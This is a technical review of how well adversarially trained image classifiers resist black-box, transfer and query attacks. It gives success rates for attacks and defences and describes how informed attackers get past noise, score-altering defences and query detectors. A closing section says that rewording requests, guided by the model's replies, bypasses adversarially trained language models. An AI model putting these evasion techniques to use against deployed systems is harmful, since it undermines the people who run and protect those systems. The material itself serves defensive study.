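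Sun's CGBA-based experiments offer slight evidence against the idea that flatter networks are easier targets. To allow for different convergence speeds, Sun ran the attack for 30 rounds on robust CIFAR-10 networks and 20 on the ordinary one. On ImageNet, it ran for 60 rounds on robust networks and 40 on ordinary ones. The attack apparently converged more slowly on the robust networks, despite their flatter boundaries.

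A lower gain also doesn't imply a higher success rate. Suppose the attacker may change an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 3, and a label-only attack needs a change of 2 on the ordinary network and 10 on the trained one. The gain is 5, well below DeepFool's 17. For a typical image, both attacks would succeed on the ordinary network and fail on the trained one, so PGD training would protect equally against both.

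Success rates at a fixed limit are the more useful measure for a defender, and they are low for label-only attacks. In *RobustBlack*, the label-only SignFlip attack succeeded about a tenth as often as AutoAttack on the PGD-trained ImageNet network.

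## What happens when the attacker makes changes that training did not cover?

PGD training protects a network mainly against the kind of change used in training. Other kinds can undo most of the protection, and a test with PGD may not reveal the loss. The clearest example is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Within that limit, Square Attack is only slightly stronger than PGD. Under an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, the network's accuracy is 69.2% against PGD with one start but 2.4% against Square Attack.

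### An ℓ2 attack on an ℓ∞-trained network

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the network at three ℓ2 limits, allowing each query attack up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the network's remaining accuracy.

| Attack | Limit 2.0 | Limit 2.5 | Limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
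| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack, 1 run | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At the middle perturbation limit, even PGD with 100 starts overestimates robust accuracy by more than 33 percentage points. The most effective attack used only the model's class scores.

As with the usual CIFAR-10 limits, neither set of allowed changes contains the other. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, far over the ℓ2 limit of 2.5, while an ℓ2 attacker can change one pixel by 1, from black to white, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. This difference explains why the network might be weak against ℓ2 changes, but not why PGD, with full access to the weights, failed to find the weakness.

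### Threshold filters

The reason lies in the network's first layer, where only three filters are active and all three work as thresholds. MNIST stores the blank background as 0 (black) and full ink as 1 (white). Suppose a filter outputs max(0, x − 0.5) for a pixel of value x. A black pixel gives 0. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise the pixel to 0.3, but the output is still 0, so the filter removes the change.

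An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels white, since √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2. Each of the four outputs then rises from 0 to 0.5, as it would for real ink. PGD does not make this change because the filter's slope is zero below 0.5, so the gradient at a black pixel is zero. Random starts help little, because an ℓ2 length of 2.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels moves each one by only 0.09. PGD can still alter pixels that are already above the threshold, which is probably how it makes the network misclassify some digits.

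In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found the same filters in their own ℓ∞-trained network. The network's loss resembled a step function, flat at first and then suddenly higher. This is gradient masking, but it matters much less within the ℓ∞ limit, where most black pixels cannot change enough to reach the step.

SignHunter's failure fits this account. It uses no gradients, but Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that it changes every pixel by the same amount. Under a limit of 2.5, that amount is again about 0.09. An attack on this network has to try large changes to a few pixels, as Square Attack does by concentrating its changes in small squares.

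Other researchers found that PGD overstates this network's ℓ2 robustness, and Mądry and colleagues confirmed this with the label-only Boundary Attack. They reported that the network was still more robust to ℓ2 attacks than an ordinary one, but Tramèr and Boneh found little advantage when they combined gradient-based and label-only attacks. At an ℓ2 limit of 2, their ℓ∞-trained network classified 11.3% of 1,000 digits correctly, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network.

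MNIST makes this kind of defence unusually easy. Tramèr and colleagues rounded every pixel to black or white before giving the image to an ordinary network, and this gave ℓ∞ robustness similar to that of PGD training. When each pixel can change by at most 0.3, no pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 can cross the midpoint, and nearly all MNIST pixels start in those ranges. Mądry and colleagues tried hand-built thresholds without success, perhaps because they kept the exact brightness of the ink, which rounding discards. Thresholds suit photographs much less well, so the MNIST result is poor evidence that PGD training masks gradients this badly on other datasets.

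### Larger changes and sparser ones

The same thresholds leave the network vulnerable to changes just beyond its training limit. For example, a threshold at 0.35 removes a change of 0.3 but lets through part of a change of 0.4. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell sharply soon after ε passed 0.3. On CIFAR-10, accuracy declined more smoothly as ε grew past 8/255.

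In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained the MNIST network at ten values of ε, but training with a larger ε did not solve the problem. At 0.3, the network reached 91.14% accuracy under the PGD attack used in training. At 0.4, it reached 11.35% on both clean and attacked digits, which is the share of ones in the test set, so it had apparently learned to answer "one" every time. Rounding each pixel at 0.5 would still separate black from white when ε is 0.4, so a robust network may well exist, and the failure probably lies in the training.

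Sharma and Chen's main experiment was a transfer attack without an ℓ∞ limit. They prepared examples on three ordinary networks with the target's architecture, using the elastic-net attack (EAD). For a perturbation δ, EAD minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The first term falls as a wrong class's score rises relative to the correct class's score on the surrogates, and stops falling once the wrong class leads by a chosen margin κ. The ℓ1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Penalising it favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. With β = 0, EAD becomes the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack. The table gives success rates against the PGD-trained network on 1,000 test digits and the average size of the successful changes.

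| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.70 | 0.42 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

An attacker with no access to the target model fooled it on almost every digit. At κ = 10, EAD succeeded eight times as often as the Carlini-Wagner attack while changing the image less in total. Its changes to individual pixels were about twice as large, which would be necessary to cross a threshold.

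Sharma and Chen argue that these examples look only minimally distorted, so the ℓ∞ norm is a bad measure of what people notice. Their supporting images come from the κ = 10 setting, where the attack succeeded on 39.9% of digits. At κ = 30, the average ℓ2 size was 4.19, and Mądry and colleagues had shown that changes of length 4 can mislead people. The 94.5% success rate at that setting may therefore include digits that have become ambiguous. The 39.9% rate is better evidence that inconspicuous changes transfer, and it is far above the few per cent that transfer attacks achieve within the ℓ∞ limit.

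### Rotations and shifts

An attacker can also rotate or shift the whole image instead of perturbing individual pixels. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. A person usually notices such a change but can still recognize the image, yet it alters many pixel values by far more than a typical ℓ∞ limit allows.

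Each change has only three parameters: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. The researchers could therefore try every combination in a grid of 31 angles and 25 shifts, 775 in all. They compared this grid search with 200 steps of PGD on the three parameters, and with picking the worst of ten random combinations.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained |
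|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 98.65% | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| PGD on angle and shift | 79.84% | 81.23% | 62.69% | 33.24% |
| Worst of 10 random | 73.32% | 51.18% | 20.13% | 19.38% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, PGD training against ℓ∞ perturbations made the network much more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. This was mainly due to the shifts. A grid search over shifts alone reduced accuracy to 34.13% for the PGD-trained network and 89.80% for the ordinary one, while rotations alone affected both about equally. On CIFAR-10, PGD training improved accuracy under attack by about three percentage points, but neither network was robust.

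PGD was the weakest attack in every column, even though it used the network's weights. Ten random guesses at the angle and shift did better using only the network's answers. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a gradient search gets stuck, and on MNIST they also found large flat areas. Under an ℓ∞ limit, by contrast, the peaks that PGD reaches have similar heights. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most adversarial examples of this kind. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further, so the coarser search misses few of them.

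PGD is bad at finding these changes, so it is also a poor way to train against them. Engstrom and colleagues instead tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. Accuracy under grid search on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.80% to 69.17%, compared with 58.90% for training on random rotations and shifts. When they also widened the training range and used the network's most common prediction across several randomly moved copies of each input, accuracy reached 82%.

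### Did PGD training promise any of this?

Defenders of PGD training can reply that its developers never claimed it would resist such changes. Mądry and colleagues said they were addressing ℓ∞ attacks, and called broader measures of visual similarity an important direction for future research.

The reply is correct, but attackers may not keep to the changes used in training. An attacker who wants a wrong answer has no reason to respect a limit of 8/255 unless a larger change would give the attack away. The little evidence about real attackers suggests that they prefer methods that take little effort. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises a joint project between industry and academia, led by Apruzzese, which could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based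 Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports the same finding for attacks on systems that detect network intrusions. It adds that the most practical attacks are simple blind changes, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

Other work on deployed systems supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the most promising ones. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) draws on tests of complete products and notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

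This evidence is limited because much of it concerns network traffic and malware, where an ℓ∞ limit on pixel values has no direct equivalent. Successful attackers also seldom publish their methods, so failing to find one who uses gradients does not prove that none exists. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed alleged real-world cases, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the US organisation MITRE. In some cases, academics had carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. The record therefore provides little evidence that real attackers carefully optimise within an ℓ∞ limit, but it also contains few confirmed attacks of any other kind on image classifiers.

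Rotations and shifts are a concern even without an attacker, because cameras and objects move. Random rotations and shifts lowered the accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network from 80.21% to 58.33%.

### Why resisting one change can weaken resistance to another

If training covers too narrow a range of changes, a defender can widen it, but resisting different changes may require different features. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with it.

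Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 times the class and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of their sum gives the correct class about 98% of the time. An attacker can reverse the average of every weak feature by changing each by 0.04, which is tiny in the ℓ∞ norm but adds up to 400 in the ℓ1 norm. Reversing the strong feature requires changing a single number by 2, which is small in the ℓ1 norm but large in the ℓ∞ norm. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack but fails under the ℓ1 attack, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the weak features.

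Tramèr and Boneh showed that no classifier can avoid this problem. Averaged over the two attacks, any classifier's error is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. They proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes and shifts, since a shift can move the strong feature away from the position the classifier relies on. This may be related to the MNIST network's weakness to shifts. But real images are much more complicated, and the proof shows only that such conflicts can exist.

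### Training against several kinds of change

Researchers usually combine attacks in one of three ways. "Max" training runs every kind of attack on each image and trains on the example with the highest loss. "Avg" training uses all the examples. A third method takes less compute because it picks one kind of attack at random each time. The strictest measure is union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack from every norm.

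Tramèr and Boneh used "max" and "avg" training on MNIST to train networks on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together, and the networks again learned thresholds. The thresholds protected against ℓ∞ changes but hid the gradient from the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, so the training loss fell without a matching gain in robustness. When the researchers added label-only attacks to the test, union accuracy was only about 50%. PGD training can therefore mask gradients even for changes that it covers.

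Adversarial training does not always mask gradients. Networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks alone seemed genuinely robust to them, even though masking would have given a lower training loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also found masked gradients in many "max" and "avg" runs, and results that depended heavily on the training settings. Its alternative, MSD, tries a step under each norm at every iteration of the attack and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

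Training on several attacks worked better on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh limited ℓ∞ changes to 4/255 and ℓ1 changes to about 7.8. Their ℓ∞-trained network had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under every attack, was only 16.4%. "Max" training, which uses the strongest attack on each image, raised union accuracy to 61.1%, about five points below the best result they estimated from networks trained on each attack separately. When the attacker could use either ℓ∞ changes or rotations and shifts, max training raised union accuracy from 8.7% to 65.7%.

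Union accuracy is still measured with the attacker limited to one kind of change per image. When Tramèr and Boneh used part of the permitted change for a rotation and shift and the rest for an ℓ∞ change, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered it less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) compared later methods under the most common limits for CIFAR-10: 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The paper's own method, also called RAMP, trains the network to give similar outputs for an image's ℓ∞ and ℓ1 adversarial examples, and mixes in some of the weight changes that ordinary training would make. All the networks in the table are ResNet-18s, tested with AutoAttack.

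| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of attack | 83.9% | 40.7% | 40.4% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 43.9% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 44.6% |

RAMP's lead over plain "max" training is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Covering three norms lowered accuracy modestly compared with an ℓ∞-trained network of the same design, which had 84.2% clean accuracy and 47.4% ℓ∞ accuracy. With larger networks, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet.

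### Results in 2025 and 2026

Recent gains have been small. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty on correlated weights to RAMP's training. The penalty raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 37.1% to 37.5% with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5 instead of 0.5, and from 59.1% to 59.9% with the ℓ2 limit at 0.5 and the ℓ∞ limit cut to 2/255. Both gains are under one point, while accuracy differs by more than 20 points between the two sets of limits.

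*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and chooses among them for each image. It reached a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the figures were 39.65% and 37.52%.

Most published robust networks are still trained against only one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that their accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst norm than under ℓ∞ attacks alone. The ℓ∞-trained models were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks, as the MNIST network had been in 2017.

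Training against more norms also helps somewhat against unforeseen changes. Jiang and Singh attacked CIFAR-10 networks in six ways absent from the networks' training: altering a few pixels, adding fog, snow or a striped texture, warping the image, and altering its JPEG encoding. An ℓ∞-trained network classified 46.2% of images correctly on average across the six attacks, but only 19.1% of images correctly under every attack. "Max" training raised the second figure to 24.4%, and RAMP raised it to 26.1%. A network designed for natural corruptions such as blur had 91.1% accuracy on those corruptions but classified no images correctly under all six attacks, so robustness to natural corruptions does not replace adversarial training.

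Robustness seems to transfer mostly in one direction. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network, trained it briefly against one attack at a time, and measured its accuracy under 21 attacks. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which alter properties such as colour or brightness, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited ones. Each round lasted only three passes through the data, so longer training on a mixture might reduce this conflict.

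## Is PGD training the best defence if attackers have only black-box access?

PGD training makes a network harder to fool with both transfer and query attacks, but it causes extra errors on clean images, so it is worthwhile only if attackers supply a large enough share of the inputs. Several defences designed for black-box attacks need less computation. Most of them work only against query attacks, and an attacker who knows about them can often get around part of the protection.

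### The break-even point

On CIFAR-10, the wide ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% accuracy on clean images, and the PGD-trained one had 87.3%. Examples transferred from a PGD-trained copy lowered the trained network's accuracy to 64.2%. Suppose that a black-box attack lowers the ordinary network's accuracy to 10%, and that attackers supply a share q of all inputs. The overall accuracies are then

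ordinary network: 95.2(1 − q) + 10q

PGD-trained network: 87.3(1 − q) + 64.2q

The two networks have equal overall error rates when the share of inputs supplied by attackers is q = 7.9/62.1, or about 12.7%. Below that share, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. For example, if attackers supply 100 of 10,000 inputs, PGD training prevents about 54 errors on those 100 and adds about 782 on the other 9,900.

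The result depends on the assumed 10%:

| Ordinary network's accuracy under attack | PGD training pays off above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.0% of inputs |
| 10% | 12.7% |
| 30% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 35.7% |
| 64.2% or more | Never |

Mądry and colleagues measured 10.9% with one ordinary surrogate, so the assumption is realistic. But the 64.2% came from a PGD-trained surrogate. If an attacker used that surrogate against both networks, the ordinary one would keep 79.7% accuracy, and PGD training would never be worthwhile. With a wide ordinary surrogate, accuracy would be 0.0% for the ordinary network and 86.0% for the PGD-trained one, and the break-even share would be 8.4%. An attacker who knew how the target had been trained could pick the more effective surrogate each time. The accuracies would then be 0.0% and 64.2%, and the break-even share would be 11.0%.

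Other researchers have made similar calculations. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) put the break-even share at about 7.1% for a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, another form of adversarial training. In an example from *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021), it was about 17%. Such calculations assume that attackers target both networks equally often. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* notes that a more vulnerable network may attract more attacks, which would favour the robust one, and that a stronger attack could change the result for either network.

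The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share in the CIFAR-10 example falls from 12.7% to 1.4%. If it does a tenth as much harm, the share rises to 59%. Carlini and colleagues conclude that when attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

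### The clean accuracy that robust networks lose

The example's loss of 7.9 points is typical for CIFAR-10. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. Some of these came from public leaderboards, and others had the same architecture as the robust model or a similar one. The table shows the average loss in percentage points.

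| Test | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The last two columns best show how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary models also differ in architecture and training data. They are still approximate. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used a related one instead. WideResNet-70-16, for example, is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which may understate the loss. On ImageNet, the reference accuracies for many architectures come from an older training recipe, so the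 loss compared with a well-trained modern network could be larger.

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, has 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. If a black-box attacker did as well against it as AutoAttack, leaving 75.3% accuracy, and lowered the best ordinary model's accuracy to 10%, the robust model would be more accurate overall once attackers supplied more than 8.3% of inputs. This holds even though the black-box attacker is assumed to be as strong against the robust model as a white-box attacker.

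Among CIFAR-10 defences under the ℓ∞ limit, a method that mixes a robust network with an ordinary one lost the least accuracy compared with the best ordinary model, at 4.3 points. But Djilani and colleagues found that the ImageNet version of this defence was unusually vulnerable to adversarial examples made with ordinary surrogate models.

### Training against weaker attacks

If black-box attacks are weaker than PGD, a defender might train on weaker attacks and keep more clean accuracy. In *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, Wang and Yu (2019) trained a classifier together with a generator, a second network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation within the limit. The generator learns to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier learns from both clean and altered images. Unlike PGD, the generator uses the same weights for all images and produces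 each perturbation without using the classifier's gradients. Wang and Yu considered this closer to a black-box attacker's position.

They compared this method with PGD training and with a version of ensemble adversarial training, which uses examples made on a fixed network. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/256. The last three columns give accuracy on PGD examples transferred from separately trained surrogates.

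| Training | Clean | White-box PGD | Ordinary surrogate | PGD-trained surrogate | Generator-trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 1.3% | 22.9% | 75.1% | 55.3% |
| PGD | 75.3% | 41.2% | 74.2% | 55.7% | 73.1% |
| Generator | 91.1% | 44.3% | 79.5% | 74.0% | 66.7% |
| Ensemble | 87.2% | 11.4% | 85.2% | 67.4% | 71.0% |

Wang and Yu also transferred FGSM examples from the same three surrogates. The generator-trained network beat the PGD-trained network in five of the six transfer tests. Wang and Yu concluded that PGD examples are so hard to train on that PGD training is at a disadvantage in many black-box situations.

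The PGD-trained network's disadvantage comes mostly from its lower clean accuracy. Examples from the ordinary surrogate lowered its accuracy by only one point and the generator-trained network's by nearly 12, but the PGD-trained network had started 16 points lower. On MNIST, where PGD training reduces clean accuracy only slightly, the disadvantage almost vanished. The worst transfer attack left the PGD-trained network with 95.0% accuracy and the generator-trained one with 95.2%.

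The tests also favoured the alternatives. Attacks usually transfer best from a surrogate trained in the same way as the target, and no attack on the ensemble-trained network used such a surrogate. The generator-trained network's lead under white-box PGD is also suspicious, because that network was trained on a weaker attack. Gradient masking could explain the lead, and a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack would have been a useful check.

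The CIFAR-10 result no longer holds for the best robust models. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, trained with β = 2, has 95.2% clean accuracy and 71.2% under AutoAttack at nearly the same limit. The generator-trained network had only 91.1% on clean images and 66.7% under its worst transfer attack. But the transformer had far more training data, which might also help training on weaker attacks. The argument for a weaker training attack is still strong on CIFAR-100, where the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary one by 21 points.

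*PubDef* (2023) takes a similar approach to transfer attacks from publicly available models, which it focuses on because they are feasible in practice and a system's other protections do not stop them. It is intended for users who can accept only a minimal loss of clean accuracy.

### Tuning the training settings

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, asked whether better settings alone could give ordinary training some black-box robustness. The learning rate had the largest effect, and it affected transfer attacks and query attacks in opposite ways. A low learning rate tends to produce a less smooth network, whose gradients differ greatly from those of a typical surrogate, so fewer adversarial examples transfer. But smaller changes to the input are then enough to fool the network, which helps an attacker who can search for them with queries.

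The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The transfer attack used ten ordinary surrogates, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. The row with five networks averages the scores of networks trained on separate parts of the data.

| Defence | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, default learning rate of 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| One network, learning rate of 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
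| One network, all settings tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Five networks, all settings tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Tuning needs no adversarial examples, and the tuned networks trained for fewer passes through the data than those with default settings. Adversarial training could take up to 40 GPU hours per model, but the resulting model was much more robust to both attacks than the tuned single network, and its clean accuracy was only one point lower. By the break-even calculation, the adversarially trained model beats the tuned single network once about 5% of inputs come from transfer attackers, or about 3% from query attackers.

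A low learning rate is less attractive on ImageNet. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but reduced clean accuracy from 69% to 47% and accuracy under query attacks from 34% to 12%.

The surrogates all used default settings, so the transfer results apply to attackers who do not know about the defence. An attacker who did know could train surrogates with the same tuned settings. If the gradients of those surrogates matched the target's better, much of the protection could disappear. The attacker could also switch to query-based attacks, and tuning did very little to protect a single network against these.

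### Adding noise

Random noise makes it harder for a query attack to compare the network's outputs for similar images. Suppose a new square in Square Attack lowers the correct class's margin from 2 to 1.9, but each reading includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The attacker will see the margin rise and wrongly discard the square about 36% of the time.

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) added random noise to each incoming image and showed that the protection depends on the size of this noise relative to the attacker's test changes. More noise protects better but causes more errors on clean images, unless the defender also trains the network on noisy images.

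Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to the values inside the network instead. They tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under Square Attack with 10,000 queries per image:

| Defence | Clean | Square Attack | Square Attack with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.1% | – |
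| Noise in the image | 94.9% | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| Noise inside the network | 94.9% | 58.4% | 23.1% |

Both kinds of noise lower clean accuracy by about 1.4 points. In the last column, the attacker knows about the noise, sends each image ten times and averages the answers. Averaging ten answers divides the noise by √10, or about 3.2, which would cut the error rate in the example above from 36% to 13%. With the same number of queries, the attacker can test only a tenth as many changes, but the attack still became far more successful.

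Noise also works against label-only attacks. SignFlip left a similar CIFAR-10 network with 6.4% accuracy without a defence and 86.0% with noise added to the image. But the noise makes adversarial examples harder for the search to find without removing them. Nguyen and colleagues assume in their analysis that the noise leaves the network's average output unchanged, so an image that fools the original network will usually fool the noisy one too. An attacker who makes that image on a surrogate doesn't need reliable answers from the target.

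Noise may be more useful alongside adversarial training than in place of it. On a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under Square Attack with 1,000 queries was 32.5% with adversarial training, 37.6% with noise inside the network and 77.8% with both. The attacker in this test did not average the network's answers to repeated queries, so accuracy with both would probably be lower against an attacker who knows about the noise.

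### Altering the scores

A defender can also keep the model's prediction unchanged but alter its scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, 2026) multiplies all the class scores by a random positive number before converting them to probabilities. The highest score stays highest, so clean accuracy does not change, but the probabilities vary widely. If two classes have scores that differ by 1, a factor of 0.5 gives the leading class a probability of 62%, and a factor of 10 gives it more than 99.99%.

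An earlier method, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), adjusts the scores so that a small step towards an error often looks like a step away from it. Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) has the same aim but works more directly, using the network's own gradients to choose probabilities that will mislead an attacker about which way to change the image.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) introduced GCD and compared it with the other methods. The table shows attack success rates on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with up to 1,000 queries per image and ε = 0.05 (about 13/255).

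| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Noise in the image | 1 point | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Noise in the scores | 0.6 points | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| Random scaling | 0 | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| AAA | 0.1 points | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| GCD | 0 | 30.7% | 14.5% |

GCD's main drawback is that it makes the network's probabilities less informative. On ImageNet, it changed them by an average of 0.58, summed over all classes. A change of that size could turn probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 into 0.51, 0.39 and 0.10, so a user who relied on the network's confidence would notice. GCD also makes each prediction take about 15% longer.

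Knowing the defence helps an attacker here too. Dashtbani designed an attack on AAA that reverses direction when progress stalls. In Javeri and colleagues' tests on an ImageNet transformer, this method raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 26.7% to 40.5%. The better of two modified attacks succeeded on 36.2% of images against random scaling and 30.1% against GCD.

The last figure is weak evidence that GCD can withstand an informed attacker. The modified attacks did worse than unmodified Square Attack, which had succeeded on 33.8% of images in the main test of the same network. One of them sends each query ten times and averages the answers, which wastes queries because GCD's answers never vary. A convincing test would need an attack designed for GCD.

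All of these methods preserve the predicted class, so however they change the scores, a label-only attacker gets the same information as before. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this for AAA. The SignFlip attack reduced the network's accuracy to 5.7% with AAA and 6.4% without a defence. Transfer attacks are also unaffected, because an image that fools the network still receives the wrong label.

### Detecting suspicious queries

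Query attacks send many nearly identical images, and a service can look for that pattern. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a history of each account's queries and cancelling the account when the history suggests an attack. In the general method described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the detector converts each image to a short summary, compares it with stored summaries and responds if the similarity exceeds a threshold, for example by rejecting the query or banning the account.

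Detection leaves the network and its predictions on clean inputs unchanged, but it can block legitimate users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that a similarity detector may flag stills from a security camera as malicious because they are nearly identical. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when few users are attackers. If one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about ten innocent accounts for every attacker.

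The detector must also store and search past queries. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that the 2019 detector required too many resources to extend beyond small datasets and caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. The Blacklight detector reduced the success rate of some leading attacks, to 0% in the best case.

That result applies to attackers who do not try to avoid detection. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that adjust the direction and size of their changes to keep each query just different enough from earlier ones. It proposes examining how queries relate as a group, because detectors that compare queries in pairs are vulnerable to this tactic.

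No detector of this kind can catch a transfer attacker who prepares an image offline and sends it once. PGD training is strongest in that case, at least when the surrogate is an ordinary network. It also forces query attackers to send more images, which should give a detector more chances to catch them.

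## Does the same pattern appear in language models?

The same pattern appears only partly in language models. As with image classifiers, training against PGD-style attacks makes them much harder to fool with gradient-based attacks. Attackers with gradients usually do more damage to image classifiers than attackers without them, but on several adversarially trained language models, rewording a request with only the model's replies as a guide worked far more often than a gradient-based search. The most likely reason is that the training did not cover rewording. The evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion weights, all much weaker than the best models of 2026, and the size of the gap varies between studies.

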